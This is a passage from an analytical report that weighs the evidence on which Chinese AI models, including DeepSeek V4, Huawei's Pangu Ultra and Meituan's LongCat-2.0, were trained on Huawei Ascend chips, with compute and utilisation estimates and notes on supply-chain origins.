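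Both surveys count every model equally, whatever its size. Suppose developers train nine small models on Ascends with 10²³ FLOP each, and one large model on Nvidia chips with 10²⁵ FLOP. Ascend's share would be 90% of the models but only about 8% of the computing power. Counting this way can also favour Nvidia, because a run as large as LongCat-2.0 adds only one model to the Chinese total. A single large run is much better evidence than dozens of small ones for judging whether Ascends could fill a frontier-scale data centre.

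### The models that do name Chinese chips

These are some of the clearest cases outside Huawei's own models:

| Model | Developer | Released | Reported training hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu | December 2021 | Ascend and Nvidia |
| Spark 3.5 | iFLYTEK | January 2024 | Chinese chips only, probably Ascend |
| Medical model | CAIR | December 2024 | Ascend 910B |
| Spark X1 | iFLYTEK | January 2025 | Chinese chips only, probably Ascend |
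| GLM-Image | Z.AI | January 2026 | Ascend only |
| Xing4.1-Preview | China Telecom | December 2026 | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs |

ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a language model, would count both as a model that used Western chips and as one that used Ascend. The label "mixed" does not show how Baidu divided the work between the two kinds of chip, so Ascends could have done most of the computation or very little.

Blablová and Rahman describe iFLYTEK's Spark 3.5 as the first language model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware, and Spark X1 as the only such reasoning model as of mid-2025. They do not name the chip, but it was probably Ascend, because they list iFLYTEK among the customers to which Huawei sent engineers to help move CUDA code to its CANN software. Their claim that Spark 3.5 was first probably excludes Huawei's own models, because Ríos and colleagues find Ascend in Epoch AI's records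 of closed models from 2023 onwards.

Z.AI announced that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator smaller than its main language models, entirely on Ascend chips. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026), a South China Morning Post article, covers GLM-Image and four other models trained on Chinese chips. Lists like this help to show that such training is possible, but not how common it is, because they leave out models trained on Nvidia chips in the same months.

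Xing4.1-Preview has the most specific hardware claim of the six. Global Times, citing media reports, says that China Telecom used the same 8,192 chips and Huawei's MindSpore software from pre-training onwards. The model has 285 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token. Engineers from Huawei and China Telecom adjusted its design to suit the chips and raised training speed by 15 to 30%. China Telecom seems to have changed suppliers, since Epoch AI lists Nvidia's A100 as the hardware for three of its earlier TeleChat models. The livestream is unusually direct evidence that a large Ascend cluster was running, but it does not show that every stage of training took place there.

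The cluster's 8,192 chips equal about 6,200 H100e, or 3% of the 186,000 that a leading training run might need. Global Times also reports that ByteDance has confirmed it completed pre-training of its open Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips. ByteDance did not name the maker in that account, and it buys from Cambricon as well as Huawei, so the chips were not necessarily Ascend.

These announcements establish only that the chips were Chinese-designed, not that they were Chinese-made.

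### Did Z.AI train GLM-5 on Ascends?

Z.AI released GLM-5, then its leading language model, in February 2026, a month after GLM-Image. Some readers took news reports about the launch to mean that Z.AI had trained GLM-5 on Chinese chips too. Part of the confusion came from a sentence about Chinese chips "for inference", which could mean either that Z.AI ran the model on those chips or that it trained the model on chips originally designed for inference.

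There is some circumstantial evidence that Z.AI trained GLM-5 on Ascends. It had just trained a smaller model on them, and the blacklist prevented it from buying Nvidia chips legally. But Z.AI announced only that customers could deploy GLM-5 on seven families of Chinese chips, including Huawei's and Cambricon's, and made no claim about training. In January, a person familiar with the matter had told the South China Morning Post that Ascends had proved effective for smaller models like GLM-Image, but that it was still unclear whether they would work for the flagship series.

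Z.AI promoted GLM-Image as a success for Ascend. Training GLM-5, a flagship model, the same way would have been a much bigger success, so Z.AI would have had a strong incentive to announce it. The company may also have depended on chips abroad. A Reuters source said the November 2026 restrictions on renting American chips could delay the later GLM-5.5, which would be surprising if Z.AI trained its flagship models entirely on Ascends in China. However, Z.AI could have changed its methods between the two models or used the rented chips only for experiments.

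Z.AI more likely than not trained GLM-5 mainly on Nvidia chips, but a survey should record its hardware as undisclosed. An automated search could easily get this wrong, because Hugging Face's program treats "Ascend" as a strong signal for Huawei, even though GLM-5's announcement mentions Ascend only as hardware for running the model. Ríos and colleagues do not name the Z.AI model behind their Ascend finding in the article. It may well be GLM-Image, and readers should be able to check this in their published data.

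## DeepSeek: a failed run on Ascend, then partial use

DeepSeek is the most closely watched of the Chinese developers that do not name their training chips. In 2025 it reportedly failed to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips. By 2026 its models ran well on them, and Huawei said that DeepSeek had used them for part of the training of one version of V4. No public document shows that DeepSeek has pre-trained a model on Ascend chips, although several reports say it plans to pre-train its next model on them.

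### The R2 attempt

The Financial Times reported the failure in *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei’s chips* (Olcott and Wu, 2025), citing three people familiar with the matter. Chinese authorities encouraged DeepSeek to adopt Ascend chips after it released its reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. DeepSeek then ran into persistent technical problems while training R1's successor, R2, on them. It moved the training to Nvidia chips and kept the Ascends for inference. The sources called the technical problems the main reason for R2's delay.

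Huawei sent a team of engineers to help DeepSeek, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run on Ascend chips. According to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025), sources blamed unstable chips, slower connections between chips and software inferior to Nvidia's. SiliconANGLE (2025) adds that the engineers had more success with inference.

Unstable chips do the most harm in training, because the chips work in lockstep. If each chip failed once every three years, for example, a cluster of 10,000 would lose a chip about every two and a half hours, and each failure could stop the entire run.

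DeepSeek has not confirmed the account. Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply* points out that nobody outside the company knows whether it used the CloudMatrix 384 or an older system. This matters for the complaint about slow links, because older Ascend servers join only eight chips on a fast network. The article also suggests that DeepSeek may have started using CANN, Huawei's software for Ascend, only that spring. DeepSeek had built its software for Nvidia chips and had trained R1 on a cluster of 50,000 of them, so it may have run out of time to convert its programs.

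### Why code written for CUDA does not carry over

An accelerator runs small programs called kernels that each do one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. CUDA is Nvidia's system for writing and running kernels, and it comes with libraries of highly tuned ones. CANN is the equivalent for Ascend.

Most AI developers use neither directly. They write in Python with PyTorch, an open-source framework that calls the kernels for them. McMahon explains in *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* that PyTorch's developers test new features on Nvidia chips first. Huawei connects PyTorch to CANN through an adapter called torch_npu, which sits outside PyTorch's main code. Changes to PyTorch aren't automatically tested with the adapter, so an update can break it.

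An adapter also helps only if a good Ascend kernel already exists. Developers of leading models invent new operations and write their own kernels, and Nvidia and Ascend chips need different code. On an Nvidia chip, a programmer writes instructions for one thread, and the hardware runs thousands of copies at once. On the Ascend 910C, one instruction processes a whole row of numbers, and the programmer must decide how to cut the data into tiles and when to move each tile between main memory and the small buffers beside the arithmetic circuits. This design works well for large, regular multiplications but badly for operations that pick scattered items out of memory.

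Teams that switch also lose the large community that answers questions about CUDA. McMahon (2025) quotes an intern who called working with the Ascend 910B "a road full of pitfalls". The intern rarely found solutions online and sometimes needed help from Huawei's engineers. Another user guessed that CANN would not be mature until 2027.

Until August 2025 Huawei distributed its CANN software mostly as finished packages, so developers who suspected a compiler fault could not inspect the compiler. That month Huawei announced that it was making CANN open source, though Tom's Hardware noted that it had not specified exactly which parts. The Ascend 950 also removes one obstacle, because it has circuits for FP8, the format in which DeepSeek trains.

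DeepSeek is now helping other developers switch to Ascend. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reported in October that DeepSeek had released software tools to make Ascend chips easier to use. The same article relays a claim by Huawei's chip subsidiary, HiSilicon, that the software barrier had fallen over the previous 18 months and that leading laboratories no longer considered CUDA as important. HiSilicon has an obvious interest in saying so, but the launch of V4 offers some support for the claim. According to TrendForce, three generations of Ascend could run V4 on the day of its release, whereas chips from makers other than Nvidia had usually lagged by months.

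### Which stages of V4 used Ascend

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens and V4-Flash on 32 trillion.

News reports differed on DeepSeek's use of Ascend chips. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had used them to train the new model. A Reuters report, relayed in The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, said only that Huawei had confirmed that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for part of V4-Flash's training. As Cunningham points out, Huawei did not specify which part.

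| Stage | Evidence of Ascend use |
|---|---|
| Running the finished models | Huawei's announcements, plus a kernel test by DeepSeek |
| Part of V4-Flash's training | Huawei's statement, which named no stage |
| Further training of V4-Pro after its release | A paper and announcements from a group in Shenzhen |
| Pre-training of either model | None |

DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), reports that the company tested a kernel for mixture-of-experts layers on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. The kernel divides the experts into small waves, so that a chip can compute one wave while the data for the next is arriving. It ran ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as versions that did not combine these steps. DeepSeek published only the CUDA version.

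The paper also gives a condition for hiding the communication completely behind the computation. For V4-Pro it is:

peak arithmetic speed ÷ link bandwidth ≤ 6,144 FLOP per byte

A 910C inside a CloudMatrix has a ratio of computing speed to link bandwidth of about 1,900 in FP16, or 3,800 if it runs 8-bit integers at twice its FP16 speed. The ratio for Nvidia's GB200 is about 5,500 in FP8. The Ascend meets the condition more easily because its arithmetic is slow relative to its links. Its connections should therefore not limit this part of the work, provided the experts fit within one CloudMatrix.

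DeepSeek does not name the chips it used for pre-training, but the technical details suggest they were Nvidia's. The paper describes the kernels in terms of Nvidia's hardware units, and DeepSeek designed them to give bit-identical results in pre-training, post-training and inference. That would be much harder if one stage ran on another company's chips. DeepSeek also mentions an existing FP8 training system. The 910C has no FP8 circuits, and the Ascend 950 entered mass production only in early 2026, probably too late to pre-train a model released in April. DeepSeek more likely used Ascends for V4-Flash's post-training or to generate data for it.

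### Post-training V4-Pro on Ascend 910Cs

In June 2026 Huawei, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute and two other research institutions in Shenzhen announced that they had post-trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. They updated every parameter, whereas methods that need less compute train only a small added layer. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026), in the South China Morning Post, presented this as a major step. Tom's Hardware objected that the announcement gave no benchmarks, running time or measure of efficiency, and that DeepSeek had not commented.

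*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a July paper from the Loop Area Institute, filled some of these gaps. It probably describes the same project, since the model and the chips match. The team started with a public recipe for training V4-Pro on CloudMatrix systems and tuned it, raising model FLOP utilisation from 11.67% to 34.22%. A customer who used the standard recipe would need about three times as many chips for the same work.

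The team found that communication took 52% of each training step before tuning. Most of that time went to combining partial results across chips and passing data between groups of chips that held different layers. Traffic between experts made up only 14.5% of the communication, as DeepSeek's condition would suggest.

Much of the computing time was also unproductive. V4 uses sparse attention, in which the model looks up only selected parts of its input. The kernel that trains this mechanism took 17% of computing time, more than any other, but the chip's arithmetic circuits were busy for less than 10% of that time. The rest was spent fetching scattered data, the work the 910C is least suited to.

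The team used an AI agent to rewrite the slowest kernels by merging long chains of small operations into single operations. One merged kernel ran almost nine times as fast as the chain it replaced. The team could not use DeepSeek's own method for scheduling work between groups of chips, because it keeps two pieces of the model on each device and the devices' memory was already more than 80% full.

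The training raised V4-Pro's average score on a set of business optimisation problems from 70.2% to 77.3%. The paper includes no comparison of the run with the same job on Nvidia chips.

Post-training of this kind is a much easier test than pre-training because it is much smaller. The paper's clearest example is a V4-Flash run that lasted 800 steps without a numerical failure. Each step covered up to about a million tokens, so the run processed at most 0.84 billion. DeepSeek pre-trained the same model on 32 trillion tokens, about 38,000 times as many, in more than 400,000 steps. During V4's pre-training, DeepSeek had to develop new techniques to control sudden spikes in the model's error rate. A run of 800 steps is weak evidence of how a cluster would handle such problems over weeks.

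The V4-Flash run also used little hardware. The paper reports 128 devices with 64 GB of memory each. A packaged 910C has twice that memory, so the team was counting logic dies and used 64 accelerators. If the Shenzhen announcement counted the same way, its 1,000 chips would be about 500 accelerators.

Other kinds of post-training demand even less of the hardware. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many possible answers, other models score them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour the better ones. Cunningham notes that most of the time is spent generating answers, which is inference, and that separate groups of chips can do this independently. If one group fails, the others can keep working.

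### Do four Huawei chips equal one of Nvidia's?

The best-known comparison of Huawei's and Nvidia's chips comes from a leaked transcript of a private meeting in July 2026, where DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions for about four hours. He reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series (Blackwell) chips. Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek paused its fundraising after the leak and that Liang was frustrated by the disclosure, which suggests that the meeting took place but does not verify the transcript's wording.

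Cunningham tested the four-to-one ratio with a model of the hardware and found that the ratio depends on the workload. The last column applies each ratio to Liang's 16,000 chips.

| Basis of comparison | Ascends per Nvidia GB300 | 16,000 Ascends equal |
|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | About 2 | 8,000 GB300s |
| Inference | 3 to 5 | 3,200 to 5,300 |
| Large-scale training | 8 to 10 | 1,600 to 2,000 |

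Liang's ratio is fair for inference and consistent with an older measurement. DeepSeek's engineers reportedly found in early tests that an Ascend 910C reached about 60% of an H100's inference performance. If a Blackwell chip equals 2.5 H100s, it would equal about 4.2 910Cs.

The training ratio is less certain. In FP8, a GB300 has about 6.6 times the peak speed of a 910C and 4.9 times that of a 950DT. For a GB300 to be worth eight to ten Huawei chips in training, its utilisation, the share of peak speed turned into useful work, must also be 1.2 to 1.5 times the 910C's or 1.6 to 2 times the 950DT's. Cunningham attributes the difference to communication delays, failures and recovery time, and assumes about 30% utilisation for Huawei. Nvidia clusters would then have to reach roughly 50 to 60% to achieve that ratio against the 950DT, which is high for a large run. If they reached 35 to 45%, a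 GB300 would be worth about six to seven 950DTs.

DeepSeek probably had enough chips to pre-train V4 on Ascends if Liang's figure is right. Cunningham approximates a training run's computation as six times the active parameters times the number of tokens, which gives about 10²⁵ FLOP for V4-Pro, or 1% of the figure reported for GPT-6 Astra. At 30% utilisation, 16,000 Ascend 910Cs would need about a month, or about 80 days at the untuned recipe's 11.67%. Both estimates leave out failures, which were among the reported reasons for abandoning R2. The obstacle was more likely keeping such a run stable and efficient than finding enough chips, although the 16,000 may have arrived too late for V4.

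DeepSeek also needs those chips to serve its users. Cunningham estimates that a fleet of that size serving mostly V4-Flash could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day, compared with demand of perhaps 3 to 10 trillion. That would leave some room for post-training, but not for a month of pre-training on the whole fleet.

### Reports about the next model

Liang told investors that training on Huawei and other Chinese chips was one of DeepSeek's biggest strategic bets and had to succeed, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training*, which cites The Information. He expected Huawei to deliver chips between the fourth quarter of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027. DeepSeek was already training a model with 2 trillion parameters and planned one with 8 trillion.

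The Standard also repeats an estimate from Chinese media that the 2-trillion-parameter model would need 30,000 H100s, 60,000 Ascend 910Cs or 30,000 Ascend 950s. The last figure looks too low, because the 950 has about half the peak FP8 speed of an H100.

On 3 November the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily, citing several industry sources, reported that DeepSeek planned to train its next-generation model, V5, on Ascends, as relayed in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, gives the Ascend 950 as the main training hardware and 2027 as the date. The Russian site iXBT's *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026) says the plan covers pre-training, which would be a first for a major DeepSeek model.

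Later that month HeadTopics' *US Chip Curbs Push Chinese AI Labs Toward Huawei Ascend Processors*, a summary of a Straits Times article, went further by saying that DeepSeek was "reportedly training" its next flagship models on Huawei chips. This is weak evidence that pre-training has begun. The summary does not name the model or the stage of training, so it could be referring to post-training or small trial runs. A November start would also be earlier than the 2027 date Li gives.

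The plan for V5 is more plausible than the R2 attempt was. The 950DT supports FP8, and its links are more than twice as fast as the 910C's. Cunningham estimates that about 27,000 of them could pre-train a model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 90 days, using 2.4 times the computation of V4-Pro. But DeepSeek reportedly intends to use the 160,000 it has ordered for its Inner Mongolia site to run models, and had no plans to train on them when the order became public. Either its plans have changed since, or the chips for V5 will come from elsewhere.

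The strongest confirmation would be a technical paper in which DeepSeek names the chip it used for V5's pre-training, the number of chips and the hours they ran. DeepSeek disclosed the chip-hours for V3 but omitted them from V4's paper. It could also publish the Ascend versions of its training kernels, which would let outsiders measure their speed. Another statement as vague as Huawei's about V4-Flash would not settle the question. Nor would a large delivery of 950DTs, because DeepSeek could use them all to serve its customers rather than to train models.

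## Meituan's LongCat-2.0 and Huawei's Pangu models: large training runs on Chinese chips

DeepSeek has not published evidence that it pre-trained a model on Ascend chips, but two other companies say they have pre-trained large models on Chinese accelerators. Huawei described two runs in 2025, on about 6,000 and 8,192 Ascends, in enough detail for outsiders to check much of the arithmetic. Meituan says it pre-trained LongCat-2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, which would be the largest such run so far. It has not named the chips, but they were probably Ascends with foreign memory. The run took about 10²⁵ FLOP, 1% of the figure reported for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

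### Estimating the size and length of a run

A rough formula gives the computation in a pre-training run:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

To make a prediction for each token, the chips use every active parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, bringing the total to six operations per active parameter. A dense model, unlike a mixture-of-experts model, uses all its parameters for every token. The formula leaves out some work, including part of the attention step, in which the model compares tokens with one another. Cunningham therefore treats the results as order-of-magnitude estimates.

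The length of the run then depends on the cluster:

days = training FLOP ÷ (chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × productive share × 86,400)

Utilisation here is measured only while training is running. The productive share is the fraction of calendar time in which training progresses, excluding stops for failures and restarts.

### Pangu Ultra: a dense model on 8,192 Ascends

Huawei's Pangu team trained Pangu Ultra, a dense model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens. By the formula, that took about 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than LongCat-2.0 needed a year later. The team's paper, *Pangu Ultra* (2025), puts the total at about 29% of the computation used to train Meta's dense model Llama 405B.

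Each server in the cluster had eight accelerators, and each accelerator had 64 GB of memory. Fast direct links joined the chips within a server, and 200-gigabit Ethernet joined the servers. This configuration matches the Ascend 910B, whose logic die has a peak FP16 speed of about 376 trillion FLOP per second if it runs as fast as each half of a 910C.

After dividing the work across the cluster and balancing the load, the team reached about 43% utilisation. Further tuning raised it to over 52%. That is a gain of nine percentage points, or about a fifth more useful work from the same chips, though the paper calls it a 9% relative improvement. Without interruptions, the run would take 93 days at 43% utilisation and 77 days at 52%.

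One large source of waste was the pipeline. The team split the model's layers into eight consecutive stages on different chips and fed each batch of text through in small pieces. The last stage has nothing to do until the first piece reaches it, and the first stage has nothing to do while the last piece finishes. Huawei's figures fit this formula:

idle share = (stages − 1) ÷ (stages − 1 + pieces × slices per chip)

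With 8 stages and 16 pieces, the chips would be idle 30% of the time (7 ÷ 23). The team gave each chip six thin slices of the model from different depths instead of one thick block. Each piece of text passes through the chips six times, which cuts the idle share to 6.8% (7 ÷ 103).

The same formula shows why larger clusters are harder to use efficiently. With four times as many chips and the same batch size, each pipeline would have received 4 pieces instead of 16, and the idle share would have been 23%, even with the thin slices. A developer can enlarge the batch to compensate, but beyond some point a larger batch adds little to what the model learns.

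The rest of the gain came mostly from merging small operations into larger kernels. One merged kernel splits a matrix multiplication into parts and sends the first results to other chips while computing the rest.

The team also had to prevent sudden spikes in the model's error rate, which can permanently damage a model. It rescaled the output of every layer, starting with smaller contributions in deeper models, and reported no spikes throughout pre-training. This is useful evidence about stability because 13.2 trillion tokens is a full-length run. The Ascend post-training runs on DeepSeek's V4 were thousands of times shorter.

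Huawei reported that the finished model scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, against 71.5% for DeepSeek-R1. Some of Huawei's other comparisons look unreliable. Before post-training, the model scored 97% on RACE-High, a reading test, against 57% for Llama 405B and 51% for DeepSeek-V3. A gap that large probably comes from a difference in how Huawei ran the test.

### Pangu Ultra MoE: lower utilisation with experts

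A mixture-of-experts model is harder to train efficiently because its chips must send tokens to the experts that will process them. Some experts also receive more tokens than others, so the other chips have to wait for the busiest one. *Pangu Ultra MoE* describes how Huawei dealt with these problems in a model with 718 billion parameters.

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend chips | About 4,000 | About 6,000 |
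| Utilisation | 18.9% | 30.0% |
| Tokens per second | 0.61 million | 1.46 million |

The two utilisation figures come from clusters of different sizes, but they are consistent with the speeds. Total speed rose 2.4-fold because the larger cluster had 1.5 times as many chips and each chip worked 1.6 times as fast. Utilisation also rose 1.6-fold.

Huawei first chose a model design that suited the chips. Its engineers simulated how quickly about 10,000 designs would train on the Ascend 910B. In a later check against the real run, the simulator predicted 15.5 seconds for a training step that took 17.2. The best designs had relatively few, wide layers. The chip's arithmetic is fast compared with its memory and links, and wide layers give it more arithmetic to do for each byte it moves. In the simulation, a model with 61 layers trained nearly 15% faster than an otherwise identical one with 66.

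The engineers then changed how the chips exchanged tokens. Servers first shared tokens over the slow links between them, and the chips inside each server then sorted those tokens over their fast links. The chips kept computing during both steps. To save memory, the engineers recalculated some intermediate results when needed and stored others in the servers' CPU memory. They also moved experts between chips to match predicted demand.

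Huawei's Pangu team rejected a common shortcut, letting an overloaded expert skip its surplus tokens. In a test model with 20 billion parameters, the shortcut skipped about 6% of tokens and made the model worse. At 718 billion parameters, it skipped about 8%.

The Shenzhen team that post-trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro later reached 34% utilisation on 910Cs, so roughly 30% seems realistic for a well-tuned mixture-of-experts model on the 910 series. Both figures come from teams with an interest in showing that Ascend works, and both were measured on clusters much smaller than Meituan's.

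### What Meituan announced

Meituan released LongCat-2.0 on 30 June 2026. Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*, described it as about the same size as DeepSeek's latest flagship. Meituan's Hugging Face page for the model, *LongCat-2.0*, lists 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active for each token, and more than 35 trillion tokens of pre-training.

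That page says the full training run and the deployment both used "AI ASIC superpods". An ASIC is a chip designed for one kind of work, and the term does not specify a country. The word "domestic" comes from the company's launch statement. *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*, a Reuters report in The Standard, quotes the company as saying it has shown it can train large models "on domestic computing clusters".

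eesel AI's *LongCat 2.0* checked the press coverage against Meituan's launch post and confirmed the figure of "over 50K AI ASICs". In April, when Meituan previewed the model, GMT8 Press had relayed a count of 50,000 to 60,000 from the Chinese outlet Jiemian. An English version of Machine Heart's *Beyond DeepSeek V4* gives 5 to 6 million, probably a mistranslation of the Chinese unit for ten thousand. Huawei has not made that many Ascends.

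Much of the engineering detail comes from *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary by the browser company Tabbit of a post by Meituan's engineers. Meituan grouped the chips into superpods of up to 48 machines, with fast links inside each superpod and Ethernet between them. Meituan says this layout raised pre-training throughput by about 30%.

The chips had less memory than the 80 GB on Nvidia's H800, and Meituan called memory the main bottleneck, as TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM* also reports. Meituan used some of the same methods as Huawei, recalculating selected results and moving data off the accelerators when memory ran out. It also put 135 billion of the model's parameters into a table of common token sequences. The model looks up entries instead of calculating with the whole table, which reduces traffic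 between experts.

The fault handling relies on deterministic kernels, which give exactly the same answer every time for the same input. Ordinary kernels often do not, because rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions, which can vary when thousands of circuits work in parallel. With deterministic kernels, engineers can repeat a calculation and treat any difference as a sign of faulty hardware or software. Machine Heart reports that the first deterministic versions ran 20 to 70 times slower than ordinary ones. For the attention kernel, Meituan's engineers cut the performance loss to about 5%.

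Meituan also checks for flipped bits in memory. Its software identifies failed links, routes traffic around them and tests repaired ones before using them again. Meituan says the run finished without a rollback, in which engineers discard progress and return to an earlier saved copy. This is stronger than any claim DeepSeek has made about Ascend, but no outsider has verified it.

Cunningham notes that Meituan did not disclose the run's exact duration, utilisation, failure rate or time lost to saving and recovery. He attributes the claims of a 70% cut in failures and a 1.5-fold gain in utilisation to Huawei, but XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* attributes them to Meituan, along with a utilisation of over 30%. If XYZ Labs is right, Meituan's utilisation was about 20% before the gain, close to Huawei's 18.9% before tuning.

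Meituan's claim covers the training run and deployment, but not the earlier experiments, which could have used other chips. Cunningham estimates that a final run may use a fifth or less of the computing power that goes into developing a model.

### How long the run took

LongCat-2.0's pre-training required about this much computation:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is almost the same as for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. If all 1.6 trillion parameters had been active for every token, the total would have been 33 times larger, so the headline parameter count makes the run look much larger than it was.

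If each chip had a peak speed of 376 trillion FLOP per second, 50,000 of them would together reach 1.88 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. At that speed the run would take 6.2 days, and at 30% utilisation it would take 20.7 days. Cunningham assumes that training was productive for 40 to 75% of the time, which lengthens the 20.7 days to between 28 and 52 days. The table shows how the duration changes with utilisation and the share of productive time.

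| Utilisation | 40% productive | 63% productive | 75% productive | 98% productive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78 days | 49 days | 41 days | 32 days |
| 30% | 52 days | 33 days | 28 days | 21 days |
| 40% | 39 days | 25 days | 21 days | 16 days |

The published figure of 33 days is Cunningham's estimate and corresponds to 30% utilisation and a productive share of about 63%. According to Tabbit, Meituan said only that the run took more than a month.

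The run could also have taken that long with much higher reliability and lower utilisation. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) says that Meituan trained an earlier model on 20 trillion tokens in 30 days, with the cluster available 98.48% of the time. If LongCat-2.0's cluster was as reliable, a month-long run implies utilisation of only about 20%.

Meituan's statement that pre-training took "millions" of accelerator-days also suggests that 33 days is slightly too short, because 33 days on 50,000 chips is only 1.65 million. Two million would take 40 days on 50,000 chips, or 33 days on 60,000.

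Huawei's measured speeds also help estimate how long the training took. Pangu Ultra MoE trained at about 240 tokens per second on each chip. At that rate, 50,000 chips would take 34 days to process LongCat-2.0's 35 trillion tokens without interruption, or 45 days if they were productive 75% of the time. This assumes that the two models need similar amounts of computation per token, but it doesn't rely on the simplified FLOP formula. A duration of five to seven weeks fits all of this evidence.

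The cluster was large by Chinese standards but small by American ones. It had about 19,000 H100e in FP16, about as much as Epoch AI attributes to the first building at Huawei's Horinger campus. At the pace of LongCat-2.0's run, the cluster would take about nine years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP.

### Which chips Meituan used

Tabbit reports that Meituan's post acknowledged HCCL, Huawei's software library for communication between Ascend chips. This is the most direct evidence that the accelerators were Ascends. Supply figures also suggest that they were. According to estimates given by Cunningham, Cambricon shipped 142,000 accelerators in 2025, and Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller Chinese designer, had delivered about 52,000 by the middle of the year. A cluster of 50,000 identical chips would have taken a third of Cambricon's annual output or nearly everything Iluvatar had delivered, but a much smaller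 share of Huawei's output.

Cunningham concludes from the memory limit that Meituan used Ascend 910Bs or comparable chips, because the 910C and the 950 series both have well over 80 GB.

That reasoning may wrongly exclude the 910C. Software can treat its two logic dies as separate 64 GB devices, as the Shenzhen team that post-trained V4-Pro did. XYZ Labs reports that other analysts inferred the chip was the 910C from the 64 GB per die and 200-gigabit network connections, though neither Meituan nor Huawei has confirmed it.

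The network is better evidence that Meituan used the 910C. Its superpods have up to 48 machines, the same number of servers as a CloudMatrix 384, whereas Pangu Ultra's 910B-style cluster had fast links only within each eight-chip server.

Meituan therefore more likely used 910Cs than 910Bs, and probably counted each die as a chip. Its 50,000 chips would then be about 25,000 packaged 910Cs, or 65 CloudMatrix systems. The duration estimates stay the same, because each die runs at the speed used in those estimates. If Meituan had instead counted whole 910Cs, the cluster would have been twice as fast, and a month-long run would have used only about 10% of its peak.

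### Chinese-designed, but probably not Chinese-made

The Standard's report describes the processors as "Chinese-made", but Meituan's disclosures do not show where any of the parts came from. TechInsights found TSMC logic dies in the samples it examined of both candidate processors, the 910B and the 910C.

SMIC could have supplied all the logic dies. At the 14 working dies per wafer calculated earlier for a die of this size, 50,000 dies would take about 3,600 wafers, a small part of one month's forecast advanced capacity. Huawei could also have used dies from its TSMC stock, and nobody outside the two companies can currently tell which source it used.

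The memory in LongCat-2.0's training cluster was almost certainly foreign. Meituan says it designed the model's sparse attention to read high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in consecutive blocks, so the chips had HBM. Meituan previewed the model in April 2026, when CXMT was still months away from even limited HBM production. At four stacks per die, the cluster needed about 200,000 stacks, under 2% of the roughly 13 million that Chinese buyers had stockpiled.

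The same applies to the Pangu runs, which Huawei finished by the spring of 2025. All three runs therefore show that developers can pre-train large models on Chinese-designed accelerators, but none was a test of a supply chain without foreign parts.

### How LongCat-2.0 compares with leading models

In Meituan's own tests, LongCat-2.0 scored close to some of the best American models of spring 2026, at least on software tasks. The scores are percentages.

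| Test | LongCat-2.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software repairs) | 59.5 | 54.2 | 58.6 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 70.8 | 70.7 | 73.8 | 78.9 |
| BrowseComp (finding facts online) | 79.9 | 85.9 | 84.4 | 84.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 88.9 | 94.3 | 93.6 | 92.4 |
| IMO-AnswerBench (competition maths) | 81.8 | 90.0 | 79.5 | 75.3 |

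Meituan ran LongCat's tests itself and copied most of the rivals' scores from their developers' reports. Different test software can easily move a score by a point or two, so LongCat's 0.9-point lead over GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro means little. Its gap of almost 10 points behind Claude Opus 4.8 is more informative.

Cunningham reports less favourable results from third-party benchmarks, which place LongCat-2.0 near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, below the leading models. The Standard cites Meituan as saying that a preview version was among the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. But Tabbit notes that the preview was offered there anonymously and free for two months, which probably accounts for much of its use.

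These scores are weak evidence about the chips, because a model's quality depends mainly on its data, design and amount of computation. An accelerator that calculates correctly should produce much the same model whoever made it. Anyone can download and test LongCat-2.0's parameters, but this does not show which chips Meituan used to train the model.

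## What a Chinese-made equivalent of Colossus 2 would need

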